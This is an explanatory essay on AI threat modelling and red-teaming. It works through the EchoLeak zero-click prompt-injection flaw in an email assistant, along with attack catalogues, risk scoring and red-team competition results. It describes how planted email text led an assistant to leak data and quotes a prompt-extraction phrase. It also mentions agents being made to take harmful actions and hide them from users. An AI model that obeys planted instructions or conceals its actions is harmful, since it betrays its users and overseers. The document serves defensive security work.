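# Red-teaming and security threat models for AI systems as assurance documents in their own right

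## What a threat model and a red-team test are, and why some keep them apart from compliance papers

A threat model is a structured record of which parts of a system are worth attacking, who might attack them and how, what defences exist, and what risk remains. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker to find out what goes wrong. Both came to AI from other fields. The Prussian army adopted a war game in 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, and the US National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s. Software engineers developed threat modelling in the late 1990s. AI developers now use both, since chatbots and automated assistants are also software that outsiders can attack, and some regulators ask to see the results.

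Suppose a family going on a long holiday lists what a burglar would want (jewellery, a laptop), how one could get in (a weak back door, the spare key at a neighbour's) and what stands in the way. This list is a threat model. The family fits a better lock but accepts the chance that someone smashes a window. That chance is a residual risk, meaning a risk that remains after the defences are in place and that someone with authority has to accept. If the family then pays a locksmith to try the back door, that is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope. A red-team exercise would set a wider task, such as getting the jewellery by any means short of damage, and the tester might persuade the neighbour to hand over the key. The family's insurer has a form with questions about locks and alarms. The completed form and its attached receipts are like a compliance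 file, the documents that a law requires as proof that an organisation meets its terms.

Any of these papers can be an assurance artefact, a document or record that an organisation keeps so that someone else can check a claim about a system. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, describe assurance as evaluating and communicating whether a system does what its makers promise and nothing else, and whether it suits the organisation and the intended use. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, imagine a one-sentence threat model in which the maker claims to have dealt with every threat it found, which would give readers nothing they could check.

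### The four questions

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions, which Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What will we do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

They came out of work at Microsoft, where Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote the paper "The threats to our products" in 1999. Shostack refined the wording between 2006 and 2014. Packt's *How To Use This Book*, the online introduction to Shostack's 2014 textbook, still lists "What are you building?" as the first question. Shostack later dropped "you" because it made security sound like a consultant's job, and "building" because it encouraged teams to re-examine everything they had finished, which is the hardest part to change.

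Teams usually answer the opening question with a diagram of how data moves through the system. The next question, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately broad so that executives and programmers can both answer it without arguing over what counts as a threat. Catalogues of known attacks help them answer it. For example, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) distinguishes a threat, which is a possible source of harm, from risk, which also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

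For each threat, the team can then reduce the risk, remove its cause, pass it to someone else or accept it. The record should also include decisions not to do something. Shostack's example is a team that stops collecting pictures of identity cards at sign-up because guarding them would be a burden and nobody uses them again.

Threat modellers first answered the question "Did we do a good job?" with a mechanical check of whether they had drawn a diagram, found threats and filed the bugs, but testing answers it better. In *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security practitioners at seven large organisations and heard that penetration tests often confirm whether the planned defences work, and tend to bring back problems that teams had left unresolved. Engineers call a record traceable when it links each threat to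 its defence, the defence to a test and the test to a result.

Analysts don't necessarily think through the questions in the order the document presents them. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) gave 12 medical-device security experts mock devices to analyse. The experts jumped around, sometimes starting from a defence or a safety concern and working back to the threat.

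### Attacks on the system and misuse of it

"AI red-teaming" covers two kinds of test that differ in who could be harmed. In security red-teaming, the tester plays an attacker who harms the system or the people who rely on it. The attacker might steal the model, tamper with the data it learns from or retrieves (data poisoning), or plant instructions in its input that make it act against its operator's or user's wishes (prompt injection). In misuse testing, the tester plays a user who wants help that could harm outsiders, such as directions for making a weapon. A model that refuses every question about weapons may still forward its user's private mail to a stranger, so a good result on misuse is poor evidence about security.

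The techniques overlap, which is one source of confusion. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, can help a user get weapon recipes or a thief extract files from a company's assistant. The expertise needed overlaps much less. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that traditional cyber red teams focus mainly on harm to organisations, and they advise anyone testing whether a model can help make weapons to consult chemists or virologists. They also cite a literature review that shows how separately the two communities work. None of its 69 papers on cyber red-teaming described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red-teaming did, but none covered routine steps of a break-in, such as scanning for weaknesses.

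Sinha and colleagues want to merge AI red-teaming with cybersecurity red-teaming because, they argue, attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the model or the software around it. Their opponents hold that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own bug bounties and flaw-reporting centres. The case for merging is strong for attacks on deployed products but weaker for misuse, where there may be no break-in for testers to imitate because the user just types a question.

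Official texts often don't distinguish security from misuse. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to make eight language models fail, for instance by getting a sum wrong or revealing a fake credit card number. That year's US executive order on AI defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities". Its examples, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes, included discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour and risks from misuse. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* keeps the opening sentence of that definition, which doesn't separate security from misuse. The same glossary defines *red team* much more narrowly, as an authorised group that emulates an adversary's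 attack on an enterprise.

A broad definition of red-teaming appeals to officials who do not yet know which failures will matter. But CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a commentary from a Georgetown University research centre on the DEF CON contest, warned that a testing requirement without a common definition would be open to interpretation. A developer could meet it with a week of clever prompts, without anyone trying to steal the model. The term's breadth also causes problems for researchers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how to compare red-team results, confines its detailed argument to jailbreaking because the general term has grown too broad.

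### What "separate" can mean

A security engineer who wants a separate threat model may mean only that it should be its own document, with its own version number and list of readers. Kohnfelder and Shostack treat it this way, calling it "the primary engineering record" of a design's security analysis. Engineers write it to guide their own decisions, and customers or officials may later get an edited copy.

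The compliance team also should not own the threat model or the red-team report, because someone whose job is to get a file accepted has a reason to prefer a short list of problems. The early red teams at the National Security Agency used independent evaluators, according to Majumdar and colleagues. In the Dutch organisations, the development teams were generally responsible for starting the threat modelling, with a facilitator from the security team. Both arrangements keep the work out of the compliance department, but only the American one also keeps it away from the people who built the system. It would be sensible for the builders to write the threat model, because they know the system best, and for people who did not build it to do the testing.

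Another reason to keep them apart is timing, since a compliance file changes when a filing falls due. Kohnfelder and Shostack would have a team reconsider its threat model when it plans a new feature, when an incident occurs, when an attack on another product makes the team ask "Could this kind of attack work against us?", or when the surroundings change. Their example of changed surroundings is a new operating-system feature that records messages which used to exist only in encrypted form. They also keep a periodic review, perhaps annual, as a backstop. Srivastava and colleagues likewise say that a team has to repeat red-teaming, especially after it restructures the application. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) gives a simple example of an outdated document, a model's published fact sheet that still puts the share of answers containing fabrications at 3% after the rate in daily use has climbed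 to 9%.

A company can have the document without the other two. If a compliance officer opens the threat model only once a year, in the week before a filing, it is in practice a compliance paper, even if the company calls it separate.

### The arguments for and against

The main argument for separation is that a compliance file covers a fixed list of questions, and attackers do not work from that list. Shostack's web guide, *Threat Modeling*, makes the related point that a team that starts from its own design can work on the systems that matter most instead of reacting to "random" issues from penetration tests or compliance. *What is threat modeling?*, the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners, puts a culture of finding and fixing design problems above "checkbox compliance".

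The Dutch interviews give this some support. Most of the organisations promoted threat modelling but seldom required it, because they feared it would become a box to tick. One interviewee expected that under compliance requirements people "will just not write stuff down anymore". This evidence comes from a small group of security staff, none of it is about AI, and it reflects what they expect of mandates rather than a measured effect. Not every mandate imposes a fixed list. Medical device regulators mostly require threat modelling, as Thompson and colleagues point out, but let the manufacturer choose the method.

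The other argument for keeping threat models apart from compliance papers is secrecy. A full threat model may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and a compliance file goes to lawyers, auditors and officials. Companies guard their threat models closely. Thompson and colleagues had to invent devices for their study because the experts would not discuss the threat models of real products, citing intellectual property.

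Kohnfelder and Shostack think most of this caution is misplaced. They say a threat model explains how a maker has secured a product, and if publishing it would help attackers, the maker probably has a vulnerability to fix. They would remove names, internal links and trade secrets but leave in the threats the maker has already dealt with, so that readers can see what the designers considered. This argument is persuasive for ordinary software but less so for AI, because it assumes the maker can fix what the document reveals. Sinha and colleagues observe that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have spent over a decade studying images altered to fool classifiers, with little progress on a defence. An honest threat model for an AI product is therefore more likely to contain an attack that still works, which is a good reason to give the full version to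 a few readers and an edited one to the rest.

One argument against keeping threat models apart from compliance files is that two records of the same system drift apart. If an engineer connects the assistant to a new data source and updates only the threat model, the compliance file still describes the old system, and a regulator reads an account that the engineers know is wrong. The work also overlaps, since both documents need to describe the system, its data flows and its risks. *TechOps* (2025), a set of documentation templates for the EU's AI Act, avoids keeping two records by putting threat modelling in the cybersecurity section of the compliance file. Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose a middle course in *AI Security Assurance*. Their framework, which they have not yet tried on a real system, lists threat modelling, security testing and compliance checks as distinct methods within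 one programme.

The law sometimes limits how far companies can keep threat models apart from compliance papers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general, requires manufacturers to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation. Kohnfelder and Shostack think this will effectively require manufacturers to publish their threat models from late 2027. Their reading goes further than the clause they quote, which requires the assessment to be in the documentation but not to be made public.

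The practical answer to both objections is for the compliance file to cite a dated version of the threat model instead of copying it. The file gives the version number and date, a summary for its wider readership, the tests the team ran against that version, and the name of whoever accepted the residual risks. The engineers keep the full text, and a regulator who needs more can ask for the cited version. The engineers may have reached version 15 while the file still cites version 12, but readers can tell from the date. Powell and Oswald propose something similar for British national security bodies, a central document of compiled evidence that draws on approved techniques, including red-teaming.

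Even with a pointer, someone has to judge after every significant change whether, say, version 15 differs enough from version 12 to call for a new filing. In the organisations that Verreydt and colleagues studied, follow-up on threat models was mostly ad hoc and, except for severe issues, usually up to the development team.

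## Building a threat model for an email assistant: the EchoLeak flaw

In January 2025, researchers at the AI security start-up Aim Security discovered that an email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak the company's data. Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, answers questions by searching the user's mail and files. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything. It is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

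An attacker might have been able to reach anything that Copilot could. Cybersecurity Dive lists chat histories, Teams conversations, and documents stored in OneDrive and SharePoint. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told the outlet that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed, though there was no evidence that anyone had attacked a customer.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Gruss thought this was very long for a fix of this kind, and attributed part of the delay to the flaw being new, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. The final fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw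 publicly on 11 June 2025. Microsoft thanked Aim, said the flaw had not affected any customers, and promised additional defences.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores appear in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

The EchoLeak attack was new because it didn't require the user to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that also began with an email and ended with data leaving the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls its attack the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a production AI system, which is too strong given the earlier flaw.

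Similar flaws have kept appearing. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one from June 2026 that needed a single click, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers another from August. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three more zero-click flaws in Copilot under the name ReLeak. Microsoft had fixed them between 17 September and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and the researchers knew of no real attacks. The same researchers had found EchoLeak, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their view that "too little progress has been made". A threat model for an email assistant should therefore treat a leak triggered by a stranger's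 email as a continuing threat, even though Microsoft has fixed earlier flaws.

### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

A fictional engineering firm with 300 staff buys an email assistant. The assistant searches the user's mailbox and the firm's shared drive, answers questions, and drafts replies, which it sends once the user approves them. The language model runs on a supplier's servers. An add-on from another company lets the assistant look up customer records.

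The firm starts by listing its assets, including its mail and documents. The assistant's permission to act for its users is also an asset, because an attacker who controls the assistant doesn't need anyone's password. The accuracy of the assistant's answers belongs on the list because staff will act on them. The list should also include the firm's instructions to the assistant, the activity logs, and the monthly budget for using the model.

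Next comes the diagram of how data moves, which in words looks like this:

1. A message from outside passes the spam filter and lands in a mailbox.
2. A user asks the assistant a question.
3. Search software picks out the messages and files that seem relevant.
4. The software joins them to the user's question and the firm's instructions, and sends the whole text to the model.
5. The model returns an answer, or a request to use a tool such as the customer look-up.
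6. The software runs the tool or shows the answer on the user's screen.

Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data.

The firm then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. In a diagram of an ordinary mail system, the spam filter would be a boundary and delivered messages would be inside it. With an AI assistant, the most important boundary is where the software joins the message to the user's question. The model receives a stranger's words and the user's words as one text and cannot reliably distinguish which are instructions. Gruss told Goldman that this mixing of trusted and untrusted data was "the basic design flaw" in such assistants.

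Another boundary lies where the model's output reaches the screen or a tool, because a stranger's email may have shaped that output. Data also crosses a boundary when it comes back from the model supplier, and when the add-on returns a customer record or installs an update.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, offers a quicker check called the "lethal trifecta". A system is open to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, takes in text that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. The firm's assistant meets all three conditions. Removing any one would stop the leak, and the ability to send data out looks like the best one to remove, since an email assistant that can't read private mail or incoming mail is not much use.

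Closing every route by which data can leave is hard. ReLeak used three, and according to AIAIAI.FYI, a documented block on outgoing traffic did not hold. The firm may also not see the data leave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. In that case the data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's own monitoring might have shown nothing. A diagram that stops at the edge of the firm's network would omit this route.

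### Attackers, their access and their knowledge

Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?", is easier to answer with particular attackers in mind, and the firm might begin with four.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Possible aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Can email staff but cannot use the assistant | Public documentation, and trials on a copy of the same product | Steal files or run up costs |
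| User | Can question the assistant, with an ordinary employee's permissions | How the assistant answers and what it refuses | Read colleagues' files |
| Insider with extra rights | Can edit shared documents or change settings | Where the firm keeps its sensitive files | Fraud, theft or sabotage |
| Supplier, or someone who has broken into one | Can change the model or the add-on | How the product works inside | Reach many customers at once |

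Reddy and Gujral's account of the EchoLeak attacker shows how precise an entry in a threat model can be. The attacker wants information from the organisation's internal files or messages. They have no inside access and can't query Copilot, but they can send an employee an email or a document. The employee has Copilot switched on and uses it at least occasionally. That last condition is easy to overlook, but the attack fails without it because the email does nothing until someone asks Copilot for help.

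The threat model also lists assumptions about the defences. Copilot had one filter for planted instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule against loading material from unapproved sites. EchoLeak got past all three. An ordinary spam filter would probably have delivered the email too, because it contained only text. Because the assumptions are written down, a reader can see which ones were wrong.

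The knowledge column goes out of date fastest. Aim's researchers began as outsiders and spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. A criminal who buys the same product can do the same, so the firm should not count on the assistant's design staying secret.

Insiders are a weak point in many defence plans. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), the American non-profit MITRE's guide to choosing security controls, notes repeatedly in its threat table that restricting access does not deal with people who already have it.

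### Catalogues of known attacks

A team that relies on memory will list the attacks it has read about lately. Catalogues are a check on this. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, from Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 paper. It is an acronym of six kinds of threat, and each applies to the firm's assistant:

- Spoofing means pretending to be someone else, as in an email that seems to come from the managing director.
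- Tampering means changing data or code, such as a price list on the shared drive.
- Repudiation means denying an action when no record can prove it, for example a user who says "I never approved that reply".
- Information disclosure means that data reaches someone who should not have it.
- Denial of service means making the assistant unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers that the attacker should not have.

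STRIDE works well for the mail server, the log-in page and the add-on, but for the model it describes outcomes better than causes. EchoLeak was information disclosure, but an engineer working from that heading in 2024 would have thought of stolen passwords and badly set file permissions. None of the six category names suggests that a sentence in a delivered email might work as a command. Adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered to make a model misjudge them, fit the categories even less well, because the attacker forges no identity and alters no stored data, but only causes the model to give a wrong answer.

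MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, fills much of this gap. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal at each stage (a "tactic", such as gaining a first foothold) and by the method (a "technique"). MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, and that a joint project with banks, software companies and others has contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A threat model that cites ATLAS should therefore give the version.

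ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked on a realistic system, and "realised" if attackers have used it in a real incident. EchoLeak falls into the "demonstrated" category.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes two shorter lists. The 2025 edition of its top ten for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, and improper handling of model output. The other five are excessive agency, leaks of the system's instructions, weaknesses in the search index, misinformation and unbounded consumption.

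The list for agents (AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions) dates from December 2025. It covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory or context poisoning, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to another, exploitation of people's trust in the agent, and "rogue agents", where the AI itself may be the attacker. The firm needs both lists because its assistant can send mail and query a database.

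OWASP renumbers its entries between editions. LLM06 means sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 list, which Reddy and Gujral use to classify EchoLeak, but excessive agency in the 2025 list. A threat model that cites "LLM06" without the edition can therefore mislead readers.

The table below matches eight attacks to the nearest entry in each catalogue. The ATLAS names come from the version that Kressel and colleagues reproduce.

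| Attack | STRIDE | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP, language models (2025) | OWASP, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Elevation of privilege | LLM prompt injection | Prompt injection | Goal hijack |
| Poisoned documents | Tampering | Erode dataset integrity | Data and model poisoning | Memory and context poisoning |
| Poisoned training data | Tampering | Poison training data | Data and model poisoning | No close match |
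| Supply-chain tampering | Tampering | ML supply chain compromise | Supply chain | Supply chain |
| Model extraction | Information disclosure | Exfiltration via ML inference API | Unbounded consumption | No close match |
| Adversarial examples | No close match | Evade ML model | No close match | No close match |
| Excessive tool permissions | Elevation of privilege | LLM plugin compromise | Excessive agency | Tool misuse |
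| Cost exhaustion | Denial of service | Cost harvesting | Unbounded consumption | No close match |

*SAFE-AI* goes further by connecting threats to defences. It divides a system into four parts (the environment it runs in, the software platform, the model and the data) and names controls from NIST's standard security catalogue for each. Kressel and colleagues mark 100 of those controls as potentially affected by AI. Every row also has a residual-risk entry, which makes the guide useful to a firm that has never written one.

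The firm still has to add what is specific to it. For example, if its shared drive holds other companies' unopened tender bids, those may be worth more to a thief than everything else on the drive, and no catalogue lists them.

### How the attacks apply to the assistant

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. A user who types "repeat your instructions word for word" is attempting direct injection. Indirect injection, as in EchoLeak, hides instructions in material that the assistant reads. Web programmers dealt with an older problem, commands hidden in database queries, by checking that each input had the right form, but emails have no set form to check. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text as untrusted and keeping it apart from internal documents, filtering input and output, and limiting which sites the application may contact. They concede that stricter separation makes the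 assistant less useful, since it may ignore a relevant message from a customer. Marking helps only as far as the model handles marked text as untrusted, so the firm should not rely on it alone.

A poisoned document can contain false information without any instructions. For example, someone could edit a file on the shared drive so that it gives the wrong bank account for a subcontractor, and the assistant could then repeat the number to the accounts department. A filter that looks for commands would not catch this. Limiting who can edit important files and showing the source beside each answer are better defences.

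Poisoned training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model, a phrase that makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. The fictional firm does not train its model, so this is mostly the supplier's problem unless the firm later fine-tunes the model on past correspondence. Kressel and colleagues recommend cleaning and checking the data before use, and testing continually. They also note that the trusted data a team checks against may be incomplete.

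Supply-chain tampering reaches the assistant through something the firm bought or downloaded, such as the model, the add-on or a code library. *SAFE-AI* has separate rows for models, data, tools and the computing environment, but all four rows share one remaining risk, that an attacker has compromised a trusted supplier without anyone noticing. The firm can insist on notice of updates and rerun its tests after each one, but it can't inspect the supplier's model.

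In model extraction, an attacker asks a model many questions and uses the answers to copy it or learn how it works. A firm that rents its model has little to lose except its own instructions. But if the firm trains a model on its mail, Kressel and colleagues recommend treating that model as sensitive information, because an attacker's questions might get it to reveal the mail.

Adversarial examples can be emails as well as doctored images. An assistant's filter for suspicious emails can misjudge a message worded to get past it. The EchoLeak researchers got such a message past Copilot's filter for planted instructions. A filter's score on ordinary attack emails is therefore weak evidence of how well it will stop someone who is trying to beat it.

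Excessive tool permissions make every other attack worse. Copilot could read whatever the user could read, so how much EchoLeak exposed depended on the victim's access rights. Reddy and Gujral connect this to NIST's least-privilege control, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. The firm might apply it by limiting the customer look-up to one record at a time and requiring a user's approval before the assistant sends anything.

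In a cost exhaustion attack, an attacker runs up the firm's bill for model use by sending the assistant a large number of long messages to summarise. Kressel and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests the system will handle at once, though they still expect some extra cost or loss of service.

### Scores, tests and the risk that remains

Few firms can deal with every threat at once, so most teams score them. A common method is to rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The fictional firm ties its likelihood ratings to evidence, much as ATLAS does:

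- 1 means that nobody has shown the attack to work.
- 2 means that it has worked in a research setting.
- 3 means that it has worked on a product in use.
- 4 means that attackers have used it against someone.
- 5 means that attackers have used it against this firm.

Impact runs from 1, a nuisance, to 5, a threat to the firm's survival.

This kind of evidence lags behind events. If stolen data leaves through a provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, attackers could be using a technique for months while the firm still rates it 3. The scale is a starting point, and the team can depart from it if the team records its reasons.

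The table below follows three of the firm's threats from score to residual risk. Every number in it is invented.

| Threat | Attacker | Likelihood | Impact | Defence | Test | Result | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crafted email makes the assistant leak files | Outsider | 3 | 5 (score 15) | The assistant cannot open tender or personnel folders, and the application removes outside links from answers | Testers send 200 crafted emails to a test mailbox | 4 emails leak a planted file | 3 × 3 = 9. Managing director accepts for six months |
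| A false document makes the assistant give wrong payment details | Insider with editing rights | 3 | 4 (score 12) | Payment details come only from the finance system | Testers plant 20 false documents and ask routine questions | No false payment details, but 7 false delivery dates | 3 × 2 = 6. Finance director accepts for a year |
| A flood of long emails runs up the model bill | Outsider | 4 | 2 (score 8) | Daily spending cap | Testers send 50,000 emails in an hour to a test copy | Spending stops at the cap, and the assistant is down for five hours | 4 × 1 = 4. IT manager accepts for a year |

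In the first result, only 2% of attempts succeed, but an outsider whose email fails can send another hundred at almost no cost. The team therefore leaves the likelihood at 3 and lowers only the impact, because the assistant can no longer open the most damaging folders. When a defence sometimes fails, restricting what the assistant can open is often more useful than adding another filter.

The second test revealed a problem with delivery dates, which nobody had considered and which do not come from the finance system. The cap, the defence in the third row, prevents a ruinous bill but does so by switching the assistant off. The firm can tolerate this because staff can still search their mail by hand.

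A row like this makes the record traceable and exposes gaps. If the test column is empty, nobody knows whether the defence works. Each test entry should include the date, the model version and the number of attempts, because the success rate from one session may not reproduce in the next. Srivastava and colleagues, who warn of this, suggest repeating the run several times to get a rough benchmark. The test questions also have to suit the product, since a general set of hostile prompts would not have revealed the delivery dates.

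The last column should give a person's name as well as a number. Ignoring a residual risk should not be an option, although Kressel and colleagues list it as one, because an outsider cannot tell an ignored risk from one that nobody noticed. In the fictional firm, the managing director signs to accept the largest risk, and the acceptance expires after six months so that somebody has to review it.

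### When one number changes, and whether the numbers mean anything

If the team had scored the crafted email in the spring of 2025, before Aim published, and had believed that such attacks worked only in research settings, it would have given the email a likelihood of 2 and a score of 10. The false document, at 12, would have ranked first, and the firm would have spent its money on payment details. The news of EchoLeak in June would then have raised the email's likelihood to 3 and its score to 15, moving it into first place. If attackers started using the method, the score would rise to 20. A team that had read about the Copilot flaw of February 2024 would have put the likelihood at 3 from the start, so the ranking depended on what the team had read.

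Critics of scoring object that this is false precision because the numbers are opinions that look like measurements, and multiplying them does not make the result objective. A score of 10 can mean a frequent annoyance (5 × 2) or a rare disaster (2 × 5), which call for different responses.

EchoLeak's severity scores support the critics. Microsoft and NIST scored the flaw with the same published method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and their results differed by 1.8 points. The method has eight questions, and the GCVE entry shows that the two organisations agreed on six of them, including that the attack works over a network, needs no action by the user and exposes a great deal of confidential data. They disagreed on whether the attacker could also alter data, where Microsoft answered "low" and NIST "none". They also disagreed on whether the harm crosses from the flawed component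 into something under separate security control, which Microsoft thought it did. Changing only the second of these answers in NIST's assessment raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing the first as well raises it to 9.3. Most of the gap therefore comes from a disagreement about where the boundary lies in an AI assistant, which the two totals alone do not show.

The GCVE entry also includes an automated forecast, dated 16 November 2026, that gives EchoLeak a 7.17% probability of exploitation, higher than for 94% of listed flaws. This figure is odd because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers eighteen months earlier, leaving no unrepaired copy to attack.

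Defenders of scoring reply that a team has to decide what to fix first anyway, and that without numbers, whoever argues most forcefully will decide. Scores at least show where people disagree, as long as the team records the reasons with them. The two EchoLeak ratings can be compared answer by answer only because both organisations published their answers. Verbal labels are an alternative. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave EchoLeak three: no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. Such labels imply less precision than scores, but a team with forty threats would still have to rank the threats.

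The defenders have the better case if the team uses the scores only to sort its work and does not present them to a board or a regulator as probabilities. The team can test the ranking by moving each likelihood one step and seeing whether the order changes. In the fictional firm, raising the false document's likelihood from 3 to 4 raises its score to 16, ahead of the crafted email, so the firm should treat those two as tied and deal with both. Raising the likelihood of the flood of emails from 4 to 5 raises its score only to 10, so it stays in third place.

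## What red-team numbers show: competitions and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve a stated goal under stated conditions. When the fictional firm's testers sent 200 crafted emails to a test mailbox, four caused a planted file to leak, a success rate of 2%. Published rates range from below 1% to 100%, sometimes for the same model, because researchers count attempts differently, set different goals and give their attackers different amounts of help.

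### Two competitions, several denominators

In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people spent a month attacking AI agents for a share of $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the largest public red-teaming competition up to then. The AI security company Gray Swan hosted it, and the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and ran 22 models in them without telling participants which model was which. In each scenario, the agent had a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and the attacker had to make it do a specific thing. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' data, and the attacker had to extract another patient's records. Another sold insulin under a legal cap of $35 a vial, and the attacker had to make it charge $350.

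Participants could prompt the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read, as in EchoLeak. Automated judges marked the entries, and government experts ruled on appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Zou and colleagues report a higher overall success rate of 12.7% because they divide successes by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. They also report a rate of 100%, because every model failed at least once on every harmful behaviour in the contest. A buyer who wants to know whether an agent can be made to leak a record needs the 100% figure. The lower figures give some indication of how much work that takes.

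Attacks using planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and attacks through direct chat succeeded in 5.7%. The 27.1% figure is the relevant one for a firm worried about instructions planted in strangers' emails.

Gray Swan then ran a three-week follow-up with 464 participants and 13 models, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* All the attacks used planted instructions. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

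| Competition | What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Successes per attempt | about 3.4% |
| Spring 2025 | Successes per session | 12.7% |
| Spring 2025 | Harmful behaviours achieved at least once, every model | 100% |
| Follow-up | Successes per attempt | 3.2% |
| Follow-up | Successes per submission | 12.8% |
| Follow-up | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |

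The per-attempt rates of 3.4% and 3.2% are not directly comparable because the two contests had different goals. In most of the follow-up scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final answer, so an attack that worked but left a visible trace counted as a failure.

Rates within the follow-up are easier to compare, because most models faced a similar number of attackers. They ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, because participants had more help than a real outsider would: they could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a skilled attacker with the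 same access could do better.

### Attackers who know the defence

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account of the follow-up by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, explains that contestants keep tailoring their techniques to a particular target, as real adversaries do. This gives a competition a clear advantage over a fixed list of known attacks. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence.

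Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much this matters in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add wording to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some rely on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

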